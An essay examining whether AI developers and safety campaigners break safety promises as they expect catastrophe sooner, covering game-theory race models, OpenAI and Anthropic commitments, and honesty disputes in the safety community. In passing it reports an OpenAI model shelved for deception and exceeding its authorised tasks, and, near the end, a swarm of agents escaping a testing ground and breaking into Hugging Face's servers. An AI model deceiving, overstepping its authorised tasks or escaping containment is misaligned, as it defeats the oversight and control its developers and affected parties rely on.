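The fastest penalty available at OpenAI is an order to hold back a model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, can issue one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's corporate structure, describes trial testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, that the committee has already delayed some releases. The committee will also receive Transluce's findings without redactions, so it could learn of a breach before the public does and penalize it almost at once. Even members who expect an imminent catastrophe have a reason to act, because holding back a dangerous model might prevent it. But the committee belongs to the foundation's board, so outsiders still have to trust people within OpenAI's structure.

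Governments act more slowly. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act. The power is too new to have a track record, but the Commission's cases under other digital laws give some idea of the likely pace. It opened investigations of Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024 and fined both 13 months later. Its case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act took about two years.

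Suppose inspectors discover a breach within three months and the Commission takes another 13 months to impose a fine. Under the 50% forecast, the fine has a 73% chance of arriving before the catastrophe. If discovery takes three years and the case takes two more, the chance is 31%.

Even an immediate fine might be too small. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' sales. Allowing for the chance that catastrophe comes first, the expected fine falls to eight days' sales in the faster case and three and a half in the slower one. A company that expects to get months ahead of its rivals by breaking the rules might gladly pay that. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, which could cost much more and take effect sooner.

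These powers apply only to duties in the AI Act, such as assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. A company that breaks a voluntary promise, for example by giving inspectors less access than it announced, would not owe a fine for that alone.

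## Whether AI developers' promises weaken as the expected end approaches

AI developers make most of their safety promises voluntarily, and they keep them partly to retain the trust of staff, customers, governments and rivals. If developers who expect the end within a few years value that trust less, they will probably keep fewer of their promises.

### Three predictions and four rival explanations

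If the last-period effect is at work, the record should fit three predictions:

1. Developers break more promises as the date they expect gets closer.
2. Developers with the shortest timelines break more promises than the others.
3. Developers first break the promises that outsiders can't check, because exposure is then likely to come too late to hurt them.

Companies also break promises for reasons that have nothing to do with the end of the world.

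| Rival explanation | Why the company breaks its promise | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | Keeping it would let a rival get ahead | The company would accept the same rule if it bound everyone |
| **Money** | Keeping it takes staff or computer chips away from products | The resources go to products instead |
| **Changed facts** | The promise rested on an assumption that proved false | The company announces the change and explains it |
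| **Vagueness** | Nobody ever settled what the promise required | The company and its critics read the same words differently |

Competition is the hardest of these to separate from a last-period effect, because a lead is worth most when the race is nearly over.

### Why a short race weakens safety promises

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between AI developers that lasts a set number of rounds. A developer that ignores safety saves money and works s times as fast as a careful one, but runs a risk r of a disaster that wipes out its gains. The developers share some market income in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. If others discover that a developer is ignoring safety, it earns no market income in that round.

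In one example from Han and colleagues, the market is worth 4 a round and the prize is worth 10,000. If the race lasts 100 rounds, a developer that lost the whole market in every round would lose only 400, so the risk of exposure deters almost nobody. They found this was true even when a developer caught once lost its income in all later rounds. If the race lasts a million rounds, market income adds up to far more than the prize, and the risk of exposure becomes a strong reason to be careful.

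In the short race, only the prize matters. Measured per round, and counting the prize as 1 for a developer working at normal speed, the expected payoffs are:

- 1/2 each if both developers are careful, since they share the prize
- (1 − r)s/2 each if both are careless
- (1 − r)s for a careless developer facing a careful one, which gets nothing

If carelessness makes work s times as fast but carries a risk r, two rival developers do better when both are careful, provided r is greater than 1 − 1/s. But a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless should be careful only if r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). When carelessness makes work 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. If the risk is between them, both developers would gain from a promise to be careful, but carelessness spreads as developers copy whoever is doing best.

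Retaliation doesn't change these thresholds. A developer that responds to a careless rival by becoming careless too can match its speed but can't recover the round it has already lost. Adding more developers makes the problem worse, since it takes only one careless competitor to win the race.

### When the race could end in any round

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, instead used a game with an uncertain end. The players are two countries, such as the United States and China, racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. After each round, the game continues with probability p, the continuation probability, and it ends when AGI arrives.

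The countries have agreed to develop AI carefully, and if either one speeds up, both race from then on. A country that speeds up alone improves its chance of finishing first, which is worth R to it on average if AGI arrives in that round. Any racing makes AGI more dangerous, at a cost c to both countries. Until AGI arrives, each earns C a round if both are careful, D if both race, and F if it races alone. The agreement holds if

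c + (C − D)p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)R + (F − D)p.

The left-hand side is what a country loses by cheating, and the right-hand side is what it gains. The table uses the invented values R = 30, c = 10, C = 3, D = 2 and F = 5.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a given round | Loss from cheating | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 19.0 | 5.7 |
| **33%** | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| **50%** | 11.0 | 16.5 |
| **90%** | 10.1 | 27.3 |

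As AGI gets closer, whoever cheats has less future cooperation to lose and is more likely to win the race before a rival can respond. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within three years, countries that can check on each other every year face a 21% chance that it arrives between checks and keep the agreement, but countries that can check only every three years break it.

Fear of AGI has the opposite effect. If c were above 30, both countries would keep the agreement even if AGI were certain to arrive in the next round. So the people with the most reason to break a safety promise are those who expect AGI soon and think it will probably go well. People who expect it just as soon but believe haste would make it deadly have a strong reason to keep the promise.

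Even then, each country will race if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation also requires each side to be able to verify what the other is doing. This may not fully apply to companies, because they answer to governments and can lose staff to one another.

### A winner nobody can punish

Much of the temptation in this model arises because nobody can punish the winner. In the example, finishing first is worth 100 more than finishing second. If the loser, a court or a group of other countries could later take back 70 of that, R would fall from 30 to 9. That is less than c, so neither country would cheat even in the last round before AGI.

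A company that won the AI race might be able to ignore its rivals and perhaps its government. Today, a company's employees can resign or talk to journalists if it breaks a promise, but the company would depend on them less if AI did their work.

A rival who expects to be helpless later may not wait for proof that the other side has cheated. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) added decisive new weapons and pre-emptive strikes to a similar model, and each made competition less stable. Cooperation became possible once the model included shared risks that build up over time.

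Some promises apply only when a developer is close to building AGI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Concern for its reputation would do little to make OpenAI keep this promise, because keeping it would mean giving up a race that OpenAI might win by breaking it.

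### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI much smarter than people under human control. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Ten months later, both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research. The original promise was for work on one research problem. In August 2024,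 Altman restated it as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company", which could cover anything the company calls safety.

According to Fortune, the original wording also left unclear whether the team should get an equal share every year or most of the total in the fourth. The timing mattered because the 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been only 0.7% of what it had three years later. OpenAI could then have waited and kept its promise with a small share of its computing power, but that would have done little for researchers who needed the chips in 2023.

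Outsiders couldn't check how OpenAI was using its chips, which fits the third prediction. But the timing doesn't fit the first, because the refusals came within months of the promise, when OpenAI was saying only that superintelligence could arrive this decade. Even if its leaders had seen a 50% chance of the end before 2030, the earlier formula implies that a breach exposed after ten and a half months would have benefited OpenAI overall only if the gain was about ten times the value of other people's trust.

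That formula assumes that people stop cooperating with a company once they learn it has cheated. OpenAI lost some respected researchers, but in October 2024 investors put another $6.6 billion into it. Weak punishment and demand for its products explain this case better than a short horizon does.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have set safety measures in place before it trained or released models with certain dangerous abilities. In its announcement, Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

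Anthropic's original policy had an exception for an extreme emergency. If a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen the restrictions substantially. So from the start, expecting a catastrophe could be a reason to relax the promise, though only in narrow circumstances.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer bound it to pause on its own. Time reported that the company would now consider a delay if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also committed the company to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

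Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while AI was advancing quickly and competitors were continuing. He denied that the company was giving in to market pressure. But it had raised $30 billion earlier that month, and a company that might have to stop training is worth less to investors.

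Competition explains the change well, and so do changed facts if Anthropic had expected governments or rivals to adopt similar rules by 2026. The last-period effect explains it less well. Companies that break promises because they don't expect to be punished have no need to announce it, but Anthropic published the new policy and defended it in the press. Even an open revision can damage trust, though, because people learn to expect little from a company's next promise if it can withdraw the current one just before it becomes hard to keep.

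Anthropic loosened the promise as its models approached the abilities that might have required a pause. This timing seems to support the first prediction, but companies will tend to drop such promises late in the race even if nobody there thinks about the end, because a promise to pause before building something dangerous requires almost no sacrifice until a company can build it.

### What Anthropic reported about its own speed

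The policy also sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this among the thresholds the company had changed since its previous report.

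In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

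The public statement may have been true, but it was misleading about how close Anthropic was to its own threshold. Outsiders couldn't have known this without METR. This is the sort of lapse the third prediction describes, although it is much milder than a lie.

Uncertainty may also explain the wording. In November, most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in a new model's documentation in September, about six weeks before METR's report came out. Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that figure if it were trying to hide the acceleration.

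Before August, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Two criticised reports, six months apart, are too few to show that Anthropic's candour was declining.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to pursue harmful goals of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. It withheld much more of the evidence on how fast its research was going. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could have helped competitors. If speeding up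 rivals would make AI more dangerous, secrecy has a safety justification as well as a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also admitted in the August report that it had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of the automated filters meant to stop people from misusing its models for chemical or biological weapons. Neither its staff nor outsiders had noticed the gap earlier. A company can therefore fail to provide a safeguard for almost a year without anyone deciding to break a promise.

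Anthropic was more forthcoming about the threshold when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It wrote in its investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models. Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors, so legal liability may have encouraged candour where reputation alone had not. But the research may really have accelerated in the three months since the August report.

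### Developers that held back

In the second half of 2026, several developers made sacrifices for safety that they could have avoided. Developers would rarely do this if expecting the end soon had left them little reason to protect their reputations.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. These were internal tests, so OpenAI could probably have released the model without outsiders knowing it had missed the standard, and the decision to shelve it counts against the third prediction.

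OpenAI also had selfish reasons to hold back. Customers would soon have noticed if a model deceived them or did things they hadn't authorised. The delay was costly but not ruinous, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that more than 100 additional employees were moving from building models to safety and security work. The delay may last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

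News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had put off. Nolan wrote that it had delayed training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in general release. A training delay restrains a company much more, because a company that delays only the release can still use the model internally to build the next one. If reporters can't agree on what a company has promised, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has kept the promise.

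The delay may have cost Anthropic less than it seems. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. More than 100 people had also just protested outside its offices, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. This criticism would have given a company worried about its reputation good reason to act, which suggests that Anthropic still cared about its reputation.

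*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recruiting benefit that might keep promises from weakening. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. A good reputation that attracts researchers helps a company within months, so even a developer with a very short horizon would want to keep it. This is Anthropic's own account of its strategy, and the company has an obvious interest in believing it. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months.

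His proposals for new laws show how much competition limits what a company will do alone. He suggests requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The competition explanation predicts this willingness to accept a longer wait if everyone must observe it, whereas a company that had stopped caring about the future would have little reason to ask for the law.

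Anthropic has also met at least one dated promise early. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an automated system by 1 January 2027 that could find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its paid bug-hunting programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026. Anthropic judged its own success, but its goal was precise enough for people to see what it had to deliver.

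### How the predictions fare

The record doesn't show that developers break more promises as the expected end approaches. OpenAI's compute pledge failed early, and the most visible acts of restraint came in late 2026, when forecasts were shortest. Anthropic did loosen its pause commitment and understate its speed in 2026, but it couldn't have done either much earlier, because it had little to pause and little acceleration to report.

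The second prediction is harder to test because few companies are building the most advanced models and their leaders' beliefs are unclear. In September 2026, Amodei warned that rogue AI agents might take control of the internet, possibly within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. That month he also told an interviewer that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) criticised this as an evasive answer to whether AI could kill everyone. If his answer was sincere, Amodei expects powerful AI soon but also expects to be around afterwards. He would then still have a reputation to protect, unless his company won so decisively that it no longer needed one.

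Longer timelines don't seem to guarantee better conduct. Time reported in August 2025 that 60 British politicians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was then predicting AGI in five to ten years, later than the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic expected it.

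The third prediction has the most support. The compute pledge and the report on research speed both concerned things outsiders couldn't check. But any company tempted to cheat, however long its horizon, would start with the promises nobody can check, so this pattern is poor evidence that the horizon matters.

A better test is to compare promises by how long it takes to detect a breach. With a 10% chance of catastrophe within three years, a penalty due in three months keeps 99% of its deterrent effect and one due in three years keeps 90%. With a 50% chance, the figures are 94% and 50%. If there is a last-period effect, then as a company's leaders become more pessimistic, its slow-to-check promises should weaken much more than its quick-to-check ones, and should recover if the leaders push their forecasts back. Competition could weaken both kinds of promise at once, and it needn't ease when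 a forecast changes. Researchers would need a dated record of many promises from several companies, and of what the people who made them believed about the risk at the time.

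## Whether safety researchers and campaigners behave as if trust no longer matters

Safety researchers and campaigners make fewer public promises than AI companies do, so they leave less of a record to compare with their forecasts. Most of the evidence about their honesty is testimony from people who work in the field, and some of it is damning.

In November 2025, someone on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI publish, hoped that the AI safety community would hold itself to high standards of integrity and honour. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that he didn't think it had particularly much of either. Another reader asked him to compare it with nine other groups, including political parties, university departments, startups and religions. He guessed that people who deal with the AI safety community are more likely to be actively deceived than those who deal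 with almost any of the others. He thought only AI companies and the US military called for more wariness.

Habryka gave two main reasons, neither of which depends on how soon the world might end. The first is that many people in the field will break a rule whenever they calculate that the result would be better. The second is that they are unusually capable and deliberate. Politicians and religious leaders may say more false things, but he thinks few of them make detailed plans to change what other people believe.

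One person replied that they had never seen such planning in ten years around the community. Their organisation, which explains AI risk to the public and policymakers, planned its communication carefully and tested explanations on volunteers to find out what confused them. But it was also strict about honesty. The person would happily discuss experimental results that weakened their case, although they wouldn't normally begin with them. They also checked arguments against AI by asking whether the same reasoning would have persuaded them to shut down social media.

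Habryka thought most people do the careful planning but drop the strict honesty. He suggested that this person had avoided the worst places and was leaving out the AI companies, which he estimated employ about half of the community. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about who counts as part of the community. Habryka also said that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, did very little of what he was describing, though slightly more as it took on policy work. The group is known for its short timelines, so even in Habryka's account, the people who expect catastrophe soonest are not always the most deceptive.

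Ten years without seeing a plot is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 5% of people in the field made plans to deceive others, someone who worked closely with 30 randomly chosen colleagues would still have a 21% chance of working with no plotters. For an honest person the chance would be higher, since honest people probably choose honest colleagues. Habryka didn't count cases either, and his impression has the opposite bias, because someone who investigates scandals will meet more liars than most people do.

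### Why FTX is a poor test

Habryka's best-known example was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist who funded AI safety work. FTX collapsed in November 2022, when it could not return its customers' deposits. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for using customers' money to prop up his trading firm, Alameda Research.

LessWrong users who discussed the case offered several explanations, none of which requires a belief that the world is about to end. One called it a totally ordinary financial crime and pointed out that nobody needs a philosophy to steal from customers. Another blamed Bankman-Fried's stated willingness to keep taking double-or-nothing bets. Suppose a gamble has an 11% chance of multiplying a fortune by ten and an 89% chance of wiping it out. On average it leaves 1.1 times the original sum, so someone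 who cares only about the average will accept it. After two such gambles the average is 1.21 times the original, but there is only a 1.2% chance that any money is left. Someone who reasons like this wants a bigger fortune to use later, which makes sense only if they expect the world to last long enough for them to use it.

A third reader objected that the fraud was a terrible bet by any sensible calculation, so the theory of betting could hardly have caused it.

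FTX may still be an example of the last-period effect, but one brought on by a failing business rather than an expected global catastrophe. Once Alameda was in serious trouble, admitting it could have ended the business, so its owners had little more to lose by cheating. Any failing firm can face the same temptation.

Habryka's other example was Leverage Research, an independent organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025) describes how it fell apart, drawing on interviews with ten people connected to troubled groups on the edges of the rationalist community. That community formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better. Leverage's researchers lived together and often relied on the organisation for housing, friendship and therapy as well as work. Many came to believe in demons and other occult forces,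 and rival factions eventually used rituals against each other.

Research groups at Leverage kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier ones could not tell that others were in trouble. Groups with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to stay healthier than those that spent ten hours at a time analysing one another's minds. These problems involved isolation and secrecy, and how soon anyone expected a catastrophe played no obvious part in them.

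### Group pressure, high stakes and ambition

Two years before his accusation, Habryka (2023), in *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, had suggested that the main cause of such disasters is the wish to fit in. He described a process that can push an ordinary group to extremes:

1. A group forms around a demanding standard, such as doing as much good as possible, and members who seem to live up to it gain respect.
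2. If members feel insecure, or compete for limited money or positions, they make ever larger sacrifices to prove their devotion.
3. People who find this too much leave, so those who remain are more committed on average.
4. The rest must go further still to stand out, and profess more and more extreme beliefs.

Habryka thought that about 90% of people could be pressured into seriously immoral acts in the wrong surroundings. He thought groups devoted to saving the world were especially risky, because competing to show devotion to such ambitious goals can lead people to fraud or terrorism, while monks who compete this way mostly meditate more. He gave his whole hypothesis at most a 50% chance of explaining cases like FTX and Leverage. One reader found the part about FTX too vague to check. Another thought he blamed the wrong people, since those who join a movement to fit in rarely take its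 ideas seriously enough to do anything drastic.

Most of the people Brennan interviewed also blamed beliefs more than social pressure. The most violent case was the Zizians, a group that investigators and reporters have linked to six deaths. Brennan attributes their violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which they should always escalate when threatened. Such a policy is usually meant to make other people expect retaliation and back down. Someone who follows it cares a great deal about what others expect, so the Zizians are a poor example of people who stop caring about their reputations because they expect catastrophe.

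Brennan does describe short timelines as a source of desperation. Many rationalists expect very powerful AI soon and think it will kill everyone unless people make a heroic effort to stop it. Those who lack the skills to help may join any project that promises to make them useful, and a few end up in harmful groups. Some come to feel that the smallest details of their lives affect the fate of humanity. One interviewee said, "'something, something dead babies' justifies an awful lot."

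One interviewee doubted that rationalists were more dysfunctional than other people, and suggested that their troubles were just more interesting to read about. Ten interviews with people close to notorious groups aren't enough to show whether that's true.

Ambition could also explain much of this behavior. Habryka said that when FTX was giving away large sums, people started projects on dubious premises to appeal to it, and he thought the same was happening around the field's largest funder. Another LessWrong writer found it hard to trust safety researchers because many have worked for AI companies and could profit if AI advances faster. The writer had also heard some people admit they wanted AI soon because it might let them live forever, and suspected others of hiding the same motive behind talk of safety.

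A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that many colleagues were sincere, and that it would be shocking if half of them were not highly motivated by reducing the risk. A good point from the same discussion was that the examples of bad conduct would look much the same whether a quarter of safety researchers behaved that way or all of them did.

The table compares these explanations with the last-period effect.

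| Explanation | Who would deceive most | What would make them stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Short horizon** | People who expect the end soonest | A later forecast, or quicker exposure |
| **High stakes** | People who think a lie would save the most lives | Evidence that such lies backfire |
| **Group pressure** | Insecure members with few friends outside the group | A secure job and other friends |
| **Ambition** | People competing for money and positions | Funders who check their claims |

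One person can fit several rows at once, and a short timeline could strengthen some of the other motives. A reader of Habryka's essay observed that when a group's leaders are anxious, members may show their devotion by being anxious too. If so, claiming to expect the end very soon might become a way to gain respect.

### "I only have to do this for three years"

An organiser at PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, gives the most direct account of time pressure. The organiser wrote that people who join the group often become frustrated with protests, which take a lot of cooperation and start small. They prefer to imagine a viral post or video that changes many minds, because one person can make it in a few days. Some told the organiser that planning three to six years ahead meant not taking the danger seriously.

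The organiser suspected that many campaigners repeat "three years" as a mantra, telling themselves they only have to keep going that long before they either succeed or die. Some were so exhausted that they could see an upside to dying.

This suggests that a short time horizon makes people less willing to put effort into relationships that take years to bring benefits, including relationships of trust, though none of it is evidence of lying. Suppose a viral video does 1 unit of good immediately, while a well-organised coalition takes three years to build and then does 1 unit of good every year. If the chance of catastrophe within three years is 10%, and the yearly risk stays the same after that, the coalition's expected good is about 26 units. If the chance is 50%, it falls to about 2.2.

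Even under the gloomier forecast, the coalition is still worth twice as much as the video. It becomes worthless only to someone certain that everything will end in exactly three years. The mantra therefore replaces an uncertain end with a known one, a mistake that matters a good deal in the theory of repeated games. It also omits the possibility that the campaign succeeds, in which case the campaigners would be alive in the fourth year, among people who remember how they behaved.

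One reader asked whether this meant that nobody should prepare for the shortest timelines. The organiser asked in reply whether people were really preparing for them, or were panicking and talking themselves out of useful work because it would take too long. The organiser argued that if nothing could work within three years, people should do things that take longer. That seems right, but some useful things can be done in three years, and someone who expects a catastrophe soon has good reason to look for those first.

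*Enough about AI timelines* warns that forecasts of an early date can create panic and invite listeners to quibble about the date instead of considering the evidence that AI is dangerous.

### The charge that people promote short timelines for gain

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, argued that people in the field faced strong pressure to claim that human-level AI was near, whatever the evidence showed, and she called the result a scam. She was also suspicious of researchers who said their reasons for expecting AI soon were too dangerous to publish.

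Taylor's charge makes a last-period effect harder to detect. If a survey found that people with short timelines were less honest than everyone else, a short horizon might have made them dishonest. But the survey would find the same pattern if dishonest people exaggerated how near the end is to get money or attention. People who only pretend to expect the end soon still expect a normal future, so a short horizon can't explain their dishonesty.

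Alexander, who later wrote about which moral rules survive an emergency, objected that "scam" was the wrong word for people who honestly report conclusions that unconscious bias may have affected. Most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, so he could infer little about them from technology companies' incentives. He also thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about pressures to believe in long timelines. People should change their minds only on evidence they would be less likely to see if the claim were false, and there are biases on both sides of almost every question.

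Taylor answered that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not its founder knows it is one. She also compared her essay to a court case, where a judge doesn't refuse to hear one side because the other could speak too. Someone else added that nonprofits and academics also gain from new dangers, since people then need their advice.

But in 2019 a researcher who predicted AI within ten years could also lose respect. Most AI researchers thought it was a long way off, and many feared that exaggerated claims would cost the field its funding when the excitement passed.

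The hardest part of the dispute concerned secrecy. If a researcher believes that explaining her forecast would help someone build dangerous AI, she can't give her reasons, and she may not be able to say why she can't. Outsiders then have to take her word for it. As a compromise, one participant suggested that researchers publish their estimated dates and say how much of their reasoning they were holding back, which would at least leave a record to compare with events.

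AI has since advanced much faster than the sceptics in that discussion expected. One participant who had been wary of the hype wrote six years later that the people promoting AI, whatever their incentives, had been right that others underrated it. This weakens the suspicion that only self-interest could explain why someone in 2019 expected rapid progress, though it doesn't show that the promoters were honest, because people can also profit from a correct forecast.

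### How a short horizon can encourage candour

Fear of the consequences stops people from telling unpopular truths as well as lies. A policy adviser who thinks AI may kill everyone might keep quiet about it so that officials see her as reasonable and listen to her later. If she hopes to use that influence in five years, her chance of reaching that point is 84% under the 10% forecast used above, but only 31% under the 50% forecast. The sooner she expects catastrophe, the less she gains by keeping quiet now and the less she has to fear from looking foolish in ten years.

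Nate Soares called for this kind of openness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest guest suggested that AI might one day help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including a superintelligence wiping out humanity through a process that could start in as little as three years.

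Soares's main evidence was the reception of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which doesn't soften its message. They asked seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Soares acknowledged that the evidence was selective. Famous people he and Yudkowsky contacted without an introduction seldom replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. He was also promoting the book when he wrote this.

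Soares and a friend had drawn opposite lessons from a California bill called SB 1047, which would have required AI companies to report on safety. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction, but they were more cautious. The legislature passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write it, thought a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. The endorsements later surprised the friend, who still wasn't sure bluntness would have worked in 2023.

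Another reader agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, but warned against treating a contested claim as obvious, because listeners may feel that the speaker takes them for idiots. Soares answered that nobody should pretend to be more certain than they are. That qualification matters because people who expect catastrophe soon have less to lose by exaggerating as well as by being candid, and an outsider who hears an alarming claim can't easily tell whether it is exaggerated or candid.

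In their 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabe made a harsher version of Soares's argument. Leahy then headed Conjecture, an AI company concerned with safety. The essay claimed that many safety researchers privately wanted all work towards human-level AI to stop, and saw more than a 10% chance that everyone would otherwise die. In public, these researchers supported milder measures, such as company policies that let development continue under certain conditions. Leahy and Gabe considered it lying to hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads people, even if every sentence is true.

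They argued that this silence hurts anyone who does speak out. When Leahy and Gabe called for a halt, people told them that most of the safety community disagreed, and those who privately agreed with them didn't correct this. They also argued that people should be honest even if honesty seemed to make a catastrophe more likely, because deception has more side effects than the deceiver expects and because others copy it, especially from leaders.

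The most popular reply was that the essay stretched the word "lie". Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and this is dishonest only if they conceal their preference. *On lies and liars*, a follow-up to the essay, complained about readers who insisted that lies of omission are not lies. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a lie, but the minimum-wage example shows that people can support a compromise without misleading anyone.

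Leahy and Gabe relied on private conversations, so others can't check how common the concealment was. If their account is right, the people they accused were hiding their views to stay on good terms with AI companies and politicians, so that they could use their influence later. That counts against the last-period effect, because people who had stopped caring about their reputations wouldn't have this reason to hide their views.

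### The dismissals at OpenAI

People can also disagree about whom a safety researcher should be loyal to. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI did not give more specific reasons, but denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

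The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said that the company was still writing its policies on such investigations at the time, and that Korbak had tried to follow the existing rules.

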